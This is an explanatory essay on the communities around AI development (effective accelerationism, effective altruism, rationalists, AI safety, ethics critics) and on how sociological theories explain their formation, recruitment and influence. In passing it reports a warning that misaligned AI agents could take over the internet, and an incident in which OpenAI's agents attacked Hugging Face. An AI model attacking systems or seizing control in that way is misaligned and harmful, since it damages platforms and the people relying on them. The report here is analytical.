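# Subcultures and movements around AI development: how effective accelerationism and other communities form, recruit and shape the debate

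## Who the communities are and how they can be studied

Several informal communities have formed around the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence. Their members disagree about how fast the technology should advance, who should control it and whether it could cause human extinction. The two best known are effective accelerationism (e/acc) and the AI safety community. Effective accelerationism began on Twitter in 2022, and its supporters want AI and other technology developed as fast as possible with little regulation. The AI safety community consists of researchers, funders and advocates who work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Other groups include philosophers, investors, protesters, critics of biased software and people attached to one particular chatbot.

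For years few outsiders had reason to tell these groups apart. In April 2023 ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* still introduced them as "strange but influential subcultures" inside an insular industry. In September 2026 their quarrel became national news in the United States.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making a model's behaviour match human intentions), replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Days later, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed outside evaluators inside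 every leading company, then common limits among companies in democracies, then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments.

The Trump administration responded by attacking effective altruism. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", Trump called the fear of AI a hoax, and his adviser David Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Scribner (2026) collected these statements within the week in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reads the campaign as an effort to discredit wider public anxiety before it leads to legislation. Newspapers meanwhile had to explain the vocabulary. The Straits Times published *A normie’s guide to understanding the global AI safety debate* for readers who had just encountered the term "p(doom)", a person's stated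 probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

### The groups and where they overlap

Effective accelerationists (e/acc) argue that every delay in AI development means deaths the technology would have prevented, and that safety rules strengthen governments and the few large companies that can comply with them. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, a primer for journalists new to the subject, Justen judges that fewer people use the e/acc label than at its peak in 2024.

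The tech right adopted much of the outlook. These are technology investors and executives, allied with the American right, who favour rapid AI development and American dominance in AI. Sacks and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen are the usual examples. Unlike an online crowd, they have money and access to the White House. They also have rivals in their own coalition, because the populist part of Trump's base distrusts large technology companies.

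Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good, using evidence and calculation. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. The movement's main causes are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, according to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, an explainer by the news agency AFP. AI is only one part of the third cause, so a committed member can spend a career on malaria and have no view on AI. But Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the richest funder associated with EA, has directed more than $530 million to work on AI risk since 2016, by Justen's count.

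The rationalist community is the network around LessWrong, a forum devoted to better reasoning that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would wipe out humanity. Rationalists and effective altruists overlap heavily. According to Xataka, a Spanish technology magazine, rationalists diagnose the problem, while effective altruists fund the work and find the staff. People can also belong to the community only in part. Coxon moved among London rationalists after university and says he relates to them, but he opposes some practices associated with them, such as polyamory and veganism.

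The AI safety community includes many people from both networks but is broader than either. Prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined in 2023, and its members' concerns have since widened from extinction to include job loss, child safety and the concentration of power. Members argue over Anthropic. Some think frontier AI development needs a company that cautious, while others consider it hypocritical for building the technology it warns about.

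AI ethics critics focus on existing harms, such as biased facial recognition, exploited data workers and copyright violations. Timnit Gebru, who researched bias at Google until 2020, is a leading figure. The critics share the safety community's distrust of unregulated companies but object to the attention speculative disasters receive.

Some protest groups want AI development halted, while others want a particular data centre built somewhere else. PauseAI, an activist group seeking a halt, draws on the safety community's arguments. A resident who objects to a data centre because of electricity bills may never have heard those arguments.

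Fans of particular models want something narrower, usually for a company to keep a chatbot available and not change its personality. The clearest example is the GPT-4o users who protested when OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT in August 2025. People can be attached to a model without having a position on how fast AI should advance.

### Subculture, movement, interest group, brand

These groups differ in type as well as in opinion. A subculture is a group within a larger society with its own vocabulary, tastes, status rules and meeting places. The rationalists are a subculture, and would be even if they made no demands of governments. A social movement is a network with a shared identity that makes sustained collective demands of institutions. PauseAI can fairly be called one.

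An interest group is an organisation that presses for policies on behalf of its members or funders. It needs staff and money, but its backers need not share a culture. One example is the political committee that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman fund to oppose AI regulation. A brand is a name that distinguishes a seller's goods and that buyers associate with a certain character. Anthropic's reputation for caution is part of its brand, and Amodei writes that he wants AI companies to compete on safety. Customers who choose Claude for that reason need not have any ties to one another.

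One name can cover several of these at once, and partisans dispute which one fits. In Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an attendee at an EA conference told AFP that EA is "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement". The *New York Post* called it a "wacky cult", and the *Daily Caller* called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel". Showing that it is a cult would require looking at how members live and what happens when they leave, whereas "cartel" implies money and agreed plans.

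Justen calls a community a "tribe" if its members see AI as larger than a product or a day job, share core assumptions about it, feel some camaraderie, and have common infrastructure such as events, forums or funders. An influential idea can lack such a community. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal" technology, transformative in the way electricity was. Many people cite them, but Justen leaves the thesis off his list because nobody holds conferences or lobbies for it.

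### Why "accelerationist against doomer" is too coarse

"Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who fears catastrophe from AI, and "decel" for someone who wants AI slowed. In The Standard's *Doomers and boosters*, AFP sorted the field into doomers, accelerationists and a cautious middle, and chose Amodei as the best representative of the doomers inside the industry. The label fits him badly, because although his September essay warns that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet, it also predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

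Amodei himself attacked doomerism in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where he defined it as the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, as a quasi-religious way of thinking about risk. Coxon accepts the label under a different definition. In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he says he is "definitely a doomer" if the word means someone who thinks we will die unless we change what we are doing. That claim is conditional, and Amodei has said he agrees with Coxon more than he disagrees, so their stated beliefs are fairly close even though they use the word differently.

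A single p(doom) has the same defect. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% if companies race and 3% if they slow down, while a colleague puts it at 30% whatever anyone does. During a race, both will say 30%, but only the first has a reason to campaign for a slowdown. Amodei (2026) rejects the colleague's view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology. Timing also matters, and Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then.

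People who share a fear can also disagree bitterly about how to voice it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Amodei would both sit towards the doomer end of a line from accelerationist to doomer. Yet in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz objected that Amodei was using "doomerism" as a slur against anyone more worried than himself. He also objected that posing as the sensible middle misrepresents the dispute, because the two sides are not equally wrong.

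The populists do not fit on the line. On 15 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, spoke one after the other to nearly 300 people at a Washington assembly organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit advocacy group. According to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and hoped for a treaty with China to pause advanced development. Bannon wanted Chinese nationals out of American laboratories and curbs on any exchange of chips or knowledge. "We're not doomers," he told the audience. Both men distrust the people who run AI companies.

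Other observers divide the field differently. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) separated fear of far-future risks from alarm at chatbots and deepfakes already in use. Axios' *The three realities of AI* instead sorts people by their experience of the technology: power users who run AI agents around the clock, doubters who judge it by glitchy chatbots, and resisters who understand it and want no part of it. According to Xataka, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres see the whole contest as a dispute among closely related groups. In their view, rationalists, effective altruists and accelerationists all believe that superintelligence will come soon and decide humanity's fate, and disagree only about how fast to proceed. That criticism is fair to those three groups, but it does not describe Bannon or the resident worried about an electricity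 bill.

### Kinds of evidence and their weaknesses

Most claims about these communities rest on one or two of the following sources.

- Posts and online networks. Many accounts are pseudonymous. Until *Forbes* in 2023 identified the physicist Guillaume Verdon as the man behind @BasedBeffJezos, outside readers could not tell who was speaking for e/acc. One person can run several accounts, a tag in a profile costs nothing, and a reply may be mockery. Quiet people disappear from such data: Coxon barely had an online footprint before he became a face of AI safety.

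- Journalism and field reports. Reporters need vivid scenes. The profile of Coxon has rooftop parties in London and a night in Hong Kong when contestants at a mathematics olympiad spent leftover vouchers on hundreds of chicken nuggets. The details may all be true, but the profile also calls him one of hundreds just like him in Silicon Valley, and he became newsworthy by doing what most of them had not done.

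- Histories and maps by people with a stake. Justen discloses that he works at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Coefficient Giving funds. His guide is detailed and gives accelerationists' concerns a hearing. It also traces the safety side through thirty years of named people and arguments, and files today's ethics critics under "Bluesky AI", after a social network.

- Investigations by opponents. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* infers a premeditated campaign from forum accounts, past jobs, grants and donations. Such ties show that people could have coordinated. They would look much the same if like-minded people had reacted separately to the same alarming event. Coxon's own version is that he decided alone, then took advice from friends and safety advocates, who spread his statement. The article is also unreliable on a checkable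 point: it has the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn leading the Future of Life Institute, where AFP names the physicist Max Tegmark.

- Surveys of members. Forlini describes EA's members as 70% left-leaning, 68.8% male and 75% white, with an average age of 32.4, on the strength of the community's own 2024 survey. Those are figures for people who saw the questionnaire and chose to answer it. Nobody has a full list of effective altruists from which to draw a random sample, so the decimal points promise more than the method can deliver.

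- Interviews and ethnography. A researcher who spends months with a group learns how members explain themselves. Her hosts largely decide whom she meets, and people who drifted away are hard to find.

- Experiments. Random assignment can isolate what a message does to strangers who read it for a few minutes. Nobody can randomly assign people to years in a group house.

- Theory. Concepts from the study of earlier movements say what to look for, but a loose enough theory will fit any outcome after the fact.

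- The political record. Votes, filings and company decisions have firm dates, and the temptation is to read influence from sequence. Coxon's resignation came days before Amodei's call for a slowdown, and the Hindustan Times profile credits him with lighting the match. Amodei's essay gives two reasons for his change of mind: AI's growing part in building its successors, and a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face. Coxon is neither of them.

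## What theories of subcultures and movements predict

Sociologists developed their main theories of how unusual groups form, recruit and gain influence long before people began arguing about AI on Twitter. They studied city dwellers, clubbers, Buddhist converts, civil rights volunteers and both sides of the American abortion dispute. Each theory implies something testable about AI communities.

### How groups form

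The sociologist Claude Fischer (1975) argued in *Toward a subcultural theory of urbanism* that population size itself helps explain why big cities hold so many unconventional people. A rare interest needs a critical mass, meaning enough people within reach of one another to support friendships, meeting places and institutions. Some earlier writers thought city life dissolved people's ties and norms. Others, including Herbert Gans, thought the city itself had little effect and that its residents differed from villagers because of their class and background.

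Suppose one person in 10,000 cares intensely about whether AI could escape human control. A town of 50,000 has five such people. They can meet for dinner if they find one another, but the group probably ends when two of them lose interest. A region of 7 million has 700, enough for a weekly meeting, a few shared houses and rival factions. The number of possible friendships and rivalries grows faster than the membership. Five people form ten possible pairs and 700 form 244,650, so the region has 140 times as many members but over 24,000 times as many possible pairs.

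Migration then adds to the difference. According to a summary of Fischer's argument on the urban blog Polis (2011), unconventional people leave suburbs and rural areas to look for others like themselves, and each arrival gives the next person more reason to come. Course notes in the University of Sargodha's *Theories of Urbanism* also describe "touch and recoil", in which contact between subcultures produces new ones.

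An online forum lets people meet regardless of distance. If a billion people could read it, the same rate of interest would yield 100,000 potential members, and the five people in the small town could talk to them every evening. If critical mass were all that mattered, LessWrong and Twitter should have spread AI communities about as widely as broadband, and members should have had much less reason to move to San Francisco. Heavy clustering there would suggest that members need something they can't get from a forum. But AI companies also have offices there, and researchers would move for the jobs anyway, so a better test is whether members who don't work in AI cluster there too. The GPT-4o users who protested in 2025 are evidence on the other side, because they acted together without being based in one city.

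Sarah Thornton's *Club Cultures* (1995), a study of British dance clubs and raves, argues that members of a scene compete for "subcultural capital". This is the status a person earns by knowing what outsiders do not, such as the right records, slang and haircut. Thornton adapted the idea from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who had argued that educated taste works as a kind of wealth. Because insider knowledge loses its value when everybody has it, she found that approval from a tabloid could end a scene, whereas outrage could make it more glamorous.

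When few outsiders knew the term "P(doom)" and the "e/acc" tag, using them marked someone as an insider. Now that newspapers print glossaries, Thornton's theory implies that long-standing members will drop such terms or use them only as jokes, while newcomers keep using them seriously. Justen's impression that fewer people use the e/acc label than in 2024 fits this prediction, but it would fit a movement in decline equally well. Dated copies of profiles could show which explanation is right. If status is the reason, the earliest adopters should have removed the tag first and kept posting the same opinions. The theory also implies that the White House's attacks on effective altruism will bring the movement some recruits.

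### How groups recruit

Many people sympathise with a movement but never join it. David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson (1980) studied whether social ties explain who joins, whereas earlier writers had focused on personality. They combined published studies of other movements with their own research on American converts to Nichiren Shoshu, a Japanese form of Buddhism. Roughly four in five of those converts had joined through someone they already knew. The Hare Krishna movement was the exception. Its members lived communally and cut most outside ties, so they had few friends to invite and approached strangers in public places instead.

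The three sociologists concluded that joining depends largely on having a tie to someone in the movement and no other ties that pull the person away from it. *Patterns of Movement Recruitment* traces the second condition to the sociology of religion, where researchers explained conversion by "structural availability", meaning that a person with few close ties has nobody to object. Researchers studying political movements had stressed the opposite, that dense networks bring people in together. For AI safety, the political account suggests that a laboratory team or a circle of university friends should join more or less as a block, while the religious account suggests that the typical recruit has just moved to a new city and knows nobody.

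In 1964 the Freedom Summer project brought volunteers, most of them white students from the North, to Mississippi to register Black voters. Three civil rights workers were murdered at the start of the summer. For a 1986 study, Doug McAdam used the original applications of 720 people who went and 241 who withdrew. Most studies of recruitment lack such a record of people who nearly joined. The forms asked applicants to name people who should receive news of their activities, so McAdam could trace who knew whom. Those who went belonged to more organisations, had already done more civil rights work, and had more and stronger ties to other participants than those who withdrew.

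The two groups differed much less in conviction. In his later book *Freedom Summer*, quoted in the blog post *Activism and social linkages*, McAdam writes that the volunteers were "not appreciably more committed" than the no-shows. This doesn't show that beliefs hardly matter, because everyone in the comparison had applied to spend a dangerous summer in Mississippi, and McAdam had no indifferent people to compare them with. In his model, strong belief disposes people to act and social ties make them follow through.

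*The missing link in the diffusion of protest* (Walgrave and Wouters, 2014) describes broad agreement among scholars that mobilisation spreads mainly through personal networks, though organisations and mass media also contribute. *Networks and Mobilizing Structures*, an annotated reading list from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, summarises a 2008 study in which Chaeyoon Lim found little evidence that strong ties recruit activists better than weak ones. Ties from civic associations were more effective for recruiting protesters, and Lim concluded that what two people share matters more than how close they are. The list also includes a 2000 paper in which James Kitts pointed out that ties can hold people back as well. An AI researcher's colleagues may introduce her to safety work and also make it painful for her to resign.

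McAdam limited his claim to activism that is risky or demanding. Putting "e/acc" in a profile is neither, and a person may do it after reading one funny post. Quitting a well-paid job or changing careers is closer to volunteering in Mississippi. If most people who took such steps had only read essays and knew nobody in the movement, that would count strongly against the network theory. Jacob Coxon, who had friends among London rationalists before he left Anthropic, fits the theory, but one resignation is weak evidence. A better test would follow McAdam's design and compare people who took up an AI safety fellowship with people who won a place and turned it down.

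### How groups gain influence

A large, well-connected group can still fail to persuade anyone outside it. David Snow and Robert Benford (1988) divided persuasion into three tasks. Diagnostic framing identifies a problem and who or what is to blame, prognostic framing proposes a remedy, and motivational framing gives people a reason to act. Effective accelerationists blame regulation and want it removed, while PauseAI blames a race between companies and wants a halt. Both offer a diagnosis and a remedy, but these may not give bystanders a reason to act.

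In a 1993 study of the campaign against nuclear weapons, Benford examined the reasons activists gave one another for taking part: the danger was severe, it was urgent, action could work, and acting was a duty. The appeals to severity and effectiveness conflicted, because the more certain nuclear war sounded, the more futile a march against it seemed. An organiser who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 95% has the same problem. If Benford is right, frightening messages should persuade more people than they mobilise, and adding an achievable demand should narrow the gap. Researchers could test this by holding the stated danger constant and varying the remedy.

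Framing also suggests where alliances will break. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon could address the same Washington audience because both blame the people who run AI companies, but their proposed remedies conflict over China. Their coalition should hold together while it opposes measures like a bill that shields AI companies from state law, and split when it has to draft a policy on China.

David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg (1996), drawing heavily on the American conflict over abortion, argued that a movement is likely to provoke a countermovement when it shows signs of success, its goals threaten some group's interests, and its opponents can find political allies. The two sides then shape each other. If one side wins in court, the other turns to the legislature, and a defeat can help the losing side recruit supporters.

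The events of September 2026 appear to fit the theory closely. A leading company called for slower development, investors had money at stake, and the administration was willing to help. But e/acc began in 2022, before the open letters and congressional hearings on AI risk of 2023. The theory can explain its origin only if "success" includes the funding and jobs that the AI safety community had already obtained, and by that definition almost any movement has succeeded. The theory explains e/acc's growth better. It predicts that e/acc gained followers soon after safety advocates won something, and that safety groups raised more money after accelerationists won something. Dated follower counts and financial accounts could show either prediction to be wrong.

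It is also unclear whether the opposition should be called a countermovement. Snow and Oliver (2014) require a social movement to have some organisation and to act outside institutional channels. By that definition, the White House can be a countermovement's ally but not a countermovement itself. The e/acc accounts on Twitter clearly act outside institutional channels, but are less clearly organised.

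Scott Frickel and Neil Gross (2005) wrote about how new ideas succeed in science and scholarship. They defined a scientific or intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme that other scholars resist. In their theory, such a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars are dissatisfied with the field. It then needs jobs and funding, places such as university departments and conferences where it can recruit young scholars, and a way to present its ideas that makes sense to the rest of the discipline.

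AI safety had the money and the recruiting places, but high-status computer scientists came late. Yudkowsky is self-taught, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the subject some academic standing before Hinton and Bengio joined in 2023. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted at ten AI conferences. They found that the share on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics. If most of the rise came before 2023, the famous converts followed the movement's success and did not cause it, which would count against the first part of Frickel and Gross's theory.

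The increase cannot all be credited to the movement, because Silva and Oduro's definition of safety includes research on interpreting and securing highly capable systems, which companies selling those systems would want even if nobody had ever worried about extinction.

### The TESCREAL thesis

The theories so far would apply to any subculture or movement, but Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres have proposed one specifically about the communities around AI. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings. Singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon, and longtermists hold that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Extropians want humanity to settle space and create or become new kinds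 of minds, and cosmists want nearly the same.

Gebru and Torres (2024) argue that these ideologies drive the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do nearly any intellectual task, and that the values behind the effort descend from Anglo-American eugenics. They make three claims, about shared people, shared ideas and shared guilt, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

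**The Extropians are the strongest link through shared people.** Max More and Tom Bell launched the magazine *Extropy* in California in 1988. An email list soon followed, where people discussed life extension, uploaded minds and digital money. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson all wrote to the list in the 1990s. Yudkowsky published on Hanson's blog before he founded LessWrong. Bostrom's institute at Oxford later employed Toby Ord, a founder of effective altruism.

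Noah Smith, an economist who has spent years around San Francisco's technology scene, accepts half of this on his blog Noahpinion. He agrees that the rationalists descend from the Extropians. But he writes that effective altruism (EA) is a largely separate philosophical movement that appealed to some rationalists and took up AI safety after others had worked out the basic ideas. He is arguing against a White House political adviser who claimed in a memo that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline". Even Torres says that EA was at first concerned entirely with global poverty. On this account, calling them one lineage obscures the fact that two separate movements merged.

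Smith also remembers that San Francisco's programmers in the 2000s had a different touchstone, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for freedom on the internet. Links between members of a small intellectual world are easy to find, and they don't show by themselves how much they mattered. A stronger test would count how many of today's AI researchers and accelerationists came through these circles and how many arrived by other routes. In a sympathetic summary of the paper, Globaia notes that many people working on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies. They could still have inherited the ideas, but their lack of awareness weakens the case for a chain of personal influence.

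The claim that e/acc and longtermism share ideas has the best support. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres imagines a map of ideologies five feet wide and puts the two about an inch apart, with AI ethics about three feet away. Both camps want civilisation to grow enormously and spread into space, consider stagnation dangerous, and accept that minds without biological bodies could succeed us. Guillaume Verdon, e/acc's founder, has said that his movement and EA "align on quite a few things". Marc Andreessen went further and for a while described himself on Twitter as a "TESCREAList", as Torres reported in an earlier Truthdig article.

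In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a hostile review, Brennan concedes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen can disagree so fiercely only because they agree on so much else, including that AI will largely decide the future and that descendants of humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections would be the first thing a medieval peasant noticed.

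Brennan objects that Torres assumes everyone in a conversation believes its premises. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. A survey could test whether the bundle is real: if it is, people who accept one of the seven ideologies would tend to accept the rest. How close Torres places the groups to one another also depends on what the map measures. A map based on attitudes to regulation would place much of the AI safety community closer to the ethics critics and further from e/acc than Torres's does.

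Gebru and Torres say that the racism, ableism and other prejudices of the eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that talk of "safety" helps the movement evade accountability. Some of the history supports them. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a prominent eugenicist, and in 1996 Bostrom sent the Extropians' list a racist email, for which he apologised in 2023. But we can't tell from an idea's origin whether it is true or what its present supporters intend. If someone took up AI safety in 2023 because Hinton frightened her, Huxley's views do not explain her decision.

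Torres also argues that anyone who believes in a vast future paradise could justify almost anything to protect it. Brennan replies that members rarely follow their thought experiments that far. Large funders split their money between people alive now and the far future, and 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation, advises against harmful jobs. The actions Torres objects to include fundraising, advising governments and coaching people to speak to journalists, which all movements do. Brennan's only response to the enormous fraud committed by Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist, is that every large movement has wrongdoers and that this one condemned him. This dismisses the case too quickly, because he may be an example of the reasoning Torres fears, and the movement's later condemnation doesn't explain why he did it.

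Silva and Oduro come closest to a measurement. Of the 2,182 safety papers in their collection, eight mention race and none name Black communities. They attribute this neglect partly to the eugenic roots that Gebru and Torres describe. But their method produces some of the gap, because they placed each paper in a single category and defined research on discrimination as ethics, so a paper mainly about racial bias could hardly count as safety. The method has less effect on their finding that only three of 254 race-focused papers describe racial harm in safety terms. This finding shows that researchers on race and researchers on safety use different vocabularies, but either inherited prejudice or a division of labour between the two fields could explain that. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to study how safety organisations respond to evidence of racial harm from their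 own systems.

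## Case history: how effective accelerationism formed and spread

Effective accelerationism began as a joke among people who knew one another from Twitter. On 31 May 2022 the user @creatine_cycle posted "Just invented a new philosophy with the boys" and tagged three other pseudonymous accounts, @zestular, @BasedBeff and @bayeslord. @zestular replied with a name for it, "e/acc. effective accelerationism". *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*, an entry in the online meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme, lists this exchange as the earliest known use of the term.

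The same day, @zestular, who also went by "swarthy", published a newsletter that defined the idea in ten numbered points. Know Your Meme credits it to swarthy alone, while other sources credit all four users, perhaps because swarthy built part of the text from tweets by bayeslord and Beff Jezos. The newsletter starts from the premise that humanity's main goal is to preserve "the light of consciousness". Swarthy argued that technology and markets are growing more powerful and nobody can stop them, but that people can still influence where they lead. Swarthy defined e/acc as an effort to maximize the chance of a "technocapital singularity", a point at which technology and markets advance beyond human control.

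A day later, Beff Jezos put it more bluntly, tweeting that e/acc is what happens when machine-learning engineers "have had enough of technocrats and authoritarians" who want to be AI's gatekeepers.

### From late-night calls to a manifesto

The group talked mostly in Twitter Spaces, live audio rooms that other users can join. One of the fullest early records is an informal transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), in a file dated 3 March 2023. The speakers included Marc Andreessen, whose username is "pmarca", and Amjad Masad, who runs the programming company Replit. The typist could not always tell who was speaking, so the wording is probably approximate.

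Bayeslord recalled early calls of five to twenty people at three or four in the morning. According to Beff Jezos, they "started ripping on EAs and AI safety" and bonded over it. Bayeslord's own worry came from a 2019 paper in which Nick Bostrom considered how civilisation might survive very destructive technologies. Bayeslord read it as recommending worldwide surveillance and a world government. When Sam Bankman-Fried, then a billionaire and effective altruism's best-known donor, began to gain political influence, bayeslord started to think such a government might come about.

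Bayeslord's account may help countermovement theory explain why e/acc appeared before the open letters and hearings of 2023. If he remembered correctly, the founders were reacting to money and influence that effective altruists already had in 2022. But he was speaking after Bankman-Fried's company FTX had collapsed, which made Bankman-Fried easy to cast as the villain. Beff Jezos's tweet about gatekeepers is firmer evidence because he wrote it at the time, though it shows only a general fear that others would control AI.

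Interest grew slowly at first. Among the posts that Know Your Meme collected, a joke design for an e/acc flag got 211 likes in June 2022, and two posts that October got 176 and 214. In March 2023 a post by the musician Grimes got 4,206 likes and 763,000 views. These counts are a poor measure of support, because Know Your Meme's editors chose the examples and Grimes already had a large audience. ChatGPT had also come out by then, and almost any argument about AI had more readers than before.

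Andreessen's endorsement mattered more than likes did. On the March call, he said he was unsure whether he counted as a full effective accelerationist. He thought the main problem since the 1970s had been too little growth, which had turned politics into a fight over a fixed supply of resources. When he asked whether that view was e/acc, Beff Jezos replied "Nailed it," so Andreessen could join without changing his mind about anything.

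The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* names other technology figures who took an interest in effective accelerationism, including Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, co-founders of the software companies Notion and Intercom, and the science investor Jim O'Neill. Andreessen and Tan both added "e/acc" to their profiles. In *The Automation Race*, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joked to Beff Jezos that "you cannot out-accelerate me".

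In October 2023 Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, a 5,200-word essay that brought many of these ideas to a wider audience. According to VICE's *Major Tech Investor Calls Architect of Fascism a Saint in Unhinged Manifesto*, he argued that more capitalism would solve the problems capitalism creates, and that AI development should proceed without restraint. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and listed Beff Jezos and Bayeslord among his "patron saints".

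The columnist Ezra Klein thought this kind of rhetoric would backfire. In a passage that Fortune (2023) quoted, he called it "accelerationist in affect but decelerationist in practice", because contempt for much of society would turn people against growth. In March, Grimes had similarly warned the founders that they were frightening people at non-profits into demanding regulation.

In December 2023 *Forbes* identified the person behind the Beff Jezos account as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and now ran Extropic, a start-up that designs AI hardware. The magazine cited a voice comparison and said the article was in the public interest. Supporters called it doxxing, the hostile exposure of someone's identity. The account had 67,100 followers by then, according to Dirt, a culture newsletter. Roose thought e/acc lost some of its mystique through the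 naming, but that its followers' enthusiasm hadn't lessened.

It did change how people described the movement's origins. E/acc had called itself leaderless, and one of the other three founders had coined its name. On a podcast that December (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), the host introduced Verdon as the movement's creator. The investor Joe Lonsdale likewise writes that Verdon "started e/acc as a cultural counterforce". Later histories that credit only Verdon may do so partly because he was the only one of the four founders who became available for interviews under his own name.

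### The argument from physics

On 10 July 2022, Beff Jezos and bayeslord posted *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which explained the theory behind the jokes.

1. When energy flows through matter, the matter can rearrange itself so that it absorbs and releases more energy. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation and has proposed it as part of the explanation of how life began.

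2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and turns it into entropy. Entropy rises as energy spreads out and becomes unusable.

3. Living things reproduce because more copies use up energy faster. Evolution is a special case of the same process.

4. Intelligence speeds up adaptation, since a mind can find new resources sooner than a species can evolve to reach them. Consciousness appears when intelligence becomes large and complex enough.

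5. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Capitalism is itself a form of intelligence, because it sends resources to the organisations that are most useful to civilisation.

6. Adaptation needs variety. Regulation reduces variety, and regulators cannot predict a system as complex as an economy well enough to steer it.

7. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and help civilisation become smarter and capture more energy.

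Verdon has also expressed the goal as climbing the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use.

The claim that the universe favours some futures exponentially goes beyond the physics cited for it. The founders derive it from a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", a name that runs together three separate results. The relevant one is the Crooks fluctuation theorem, which compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

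P(forward) / P(backward) = e^σ

Here σ is the entropy the process produces, in units of Boltzmann's constant. If σ is 10, the forward process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. This helps explain why a broken glass never reassembles itself. But the theorem only compares a process with its reverse, so it can't be used to predict whether the glass will fall off the table or stay put. England's work does compare different outcomes, but their likelihood depends not only on the energy the system releases but also on how easily it can reach each outcome.

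The claim about variety relies on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher: roughly, selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. Suppose half of an economy grows at 2% a year and the other half at 6%. Average growth is 4%, the variance is 0.0004, and the average rises by 0.04 percentage points a year as the faster half becomes a larger share of the whole. If everything grew at 4%, the average would never change, so variety does speed up selection. But "fitness" here only means growth, and a harmful business, such as a cigarette company, can grow faster than a useful one, such as a hospital.

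The most common objection is to the last step, which infers what people should do from what the universe does. A reader commenting under the founders' text imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because it is "the will of the universe" that her body return its nutrients to the soil. Even if the doctor is right about what happens to her body, that gives her no reason to want to die.

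In *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruists, one critic reports that supporters answer this objection by saying it is pointless to fight the universe because you will lose. That reply predicts what will happen but doesn't address whether it would be good. It also fits badly with the original newsletter, which says "This force cannot be stopped" but later says, in capitals, that humans have agency right now. If nobody could slow technology down, e/acc would have no reason to worry about regulators. Regulators are products of evolution too, so the physics can't show that they work against the universe while entrepreneurs work with it.

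The founders have a better reply, because their newsletter starts from a value rather than from physics. If consciousness is good and growth produces more of it, we have a reason to want growth, and physics matters only for how to get it. A commenter in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* defends Verdon along these lines, saying that Verdon doubts AI would kill everyone and thinks a world with less consciousness would be worse.

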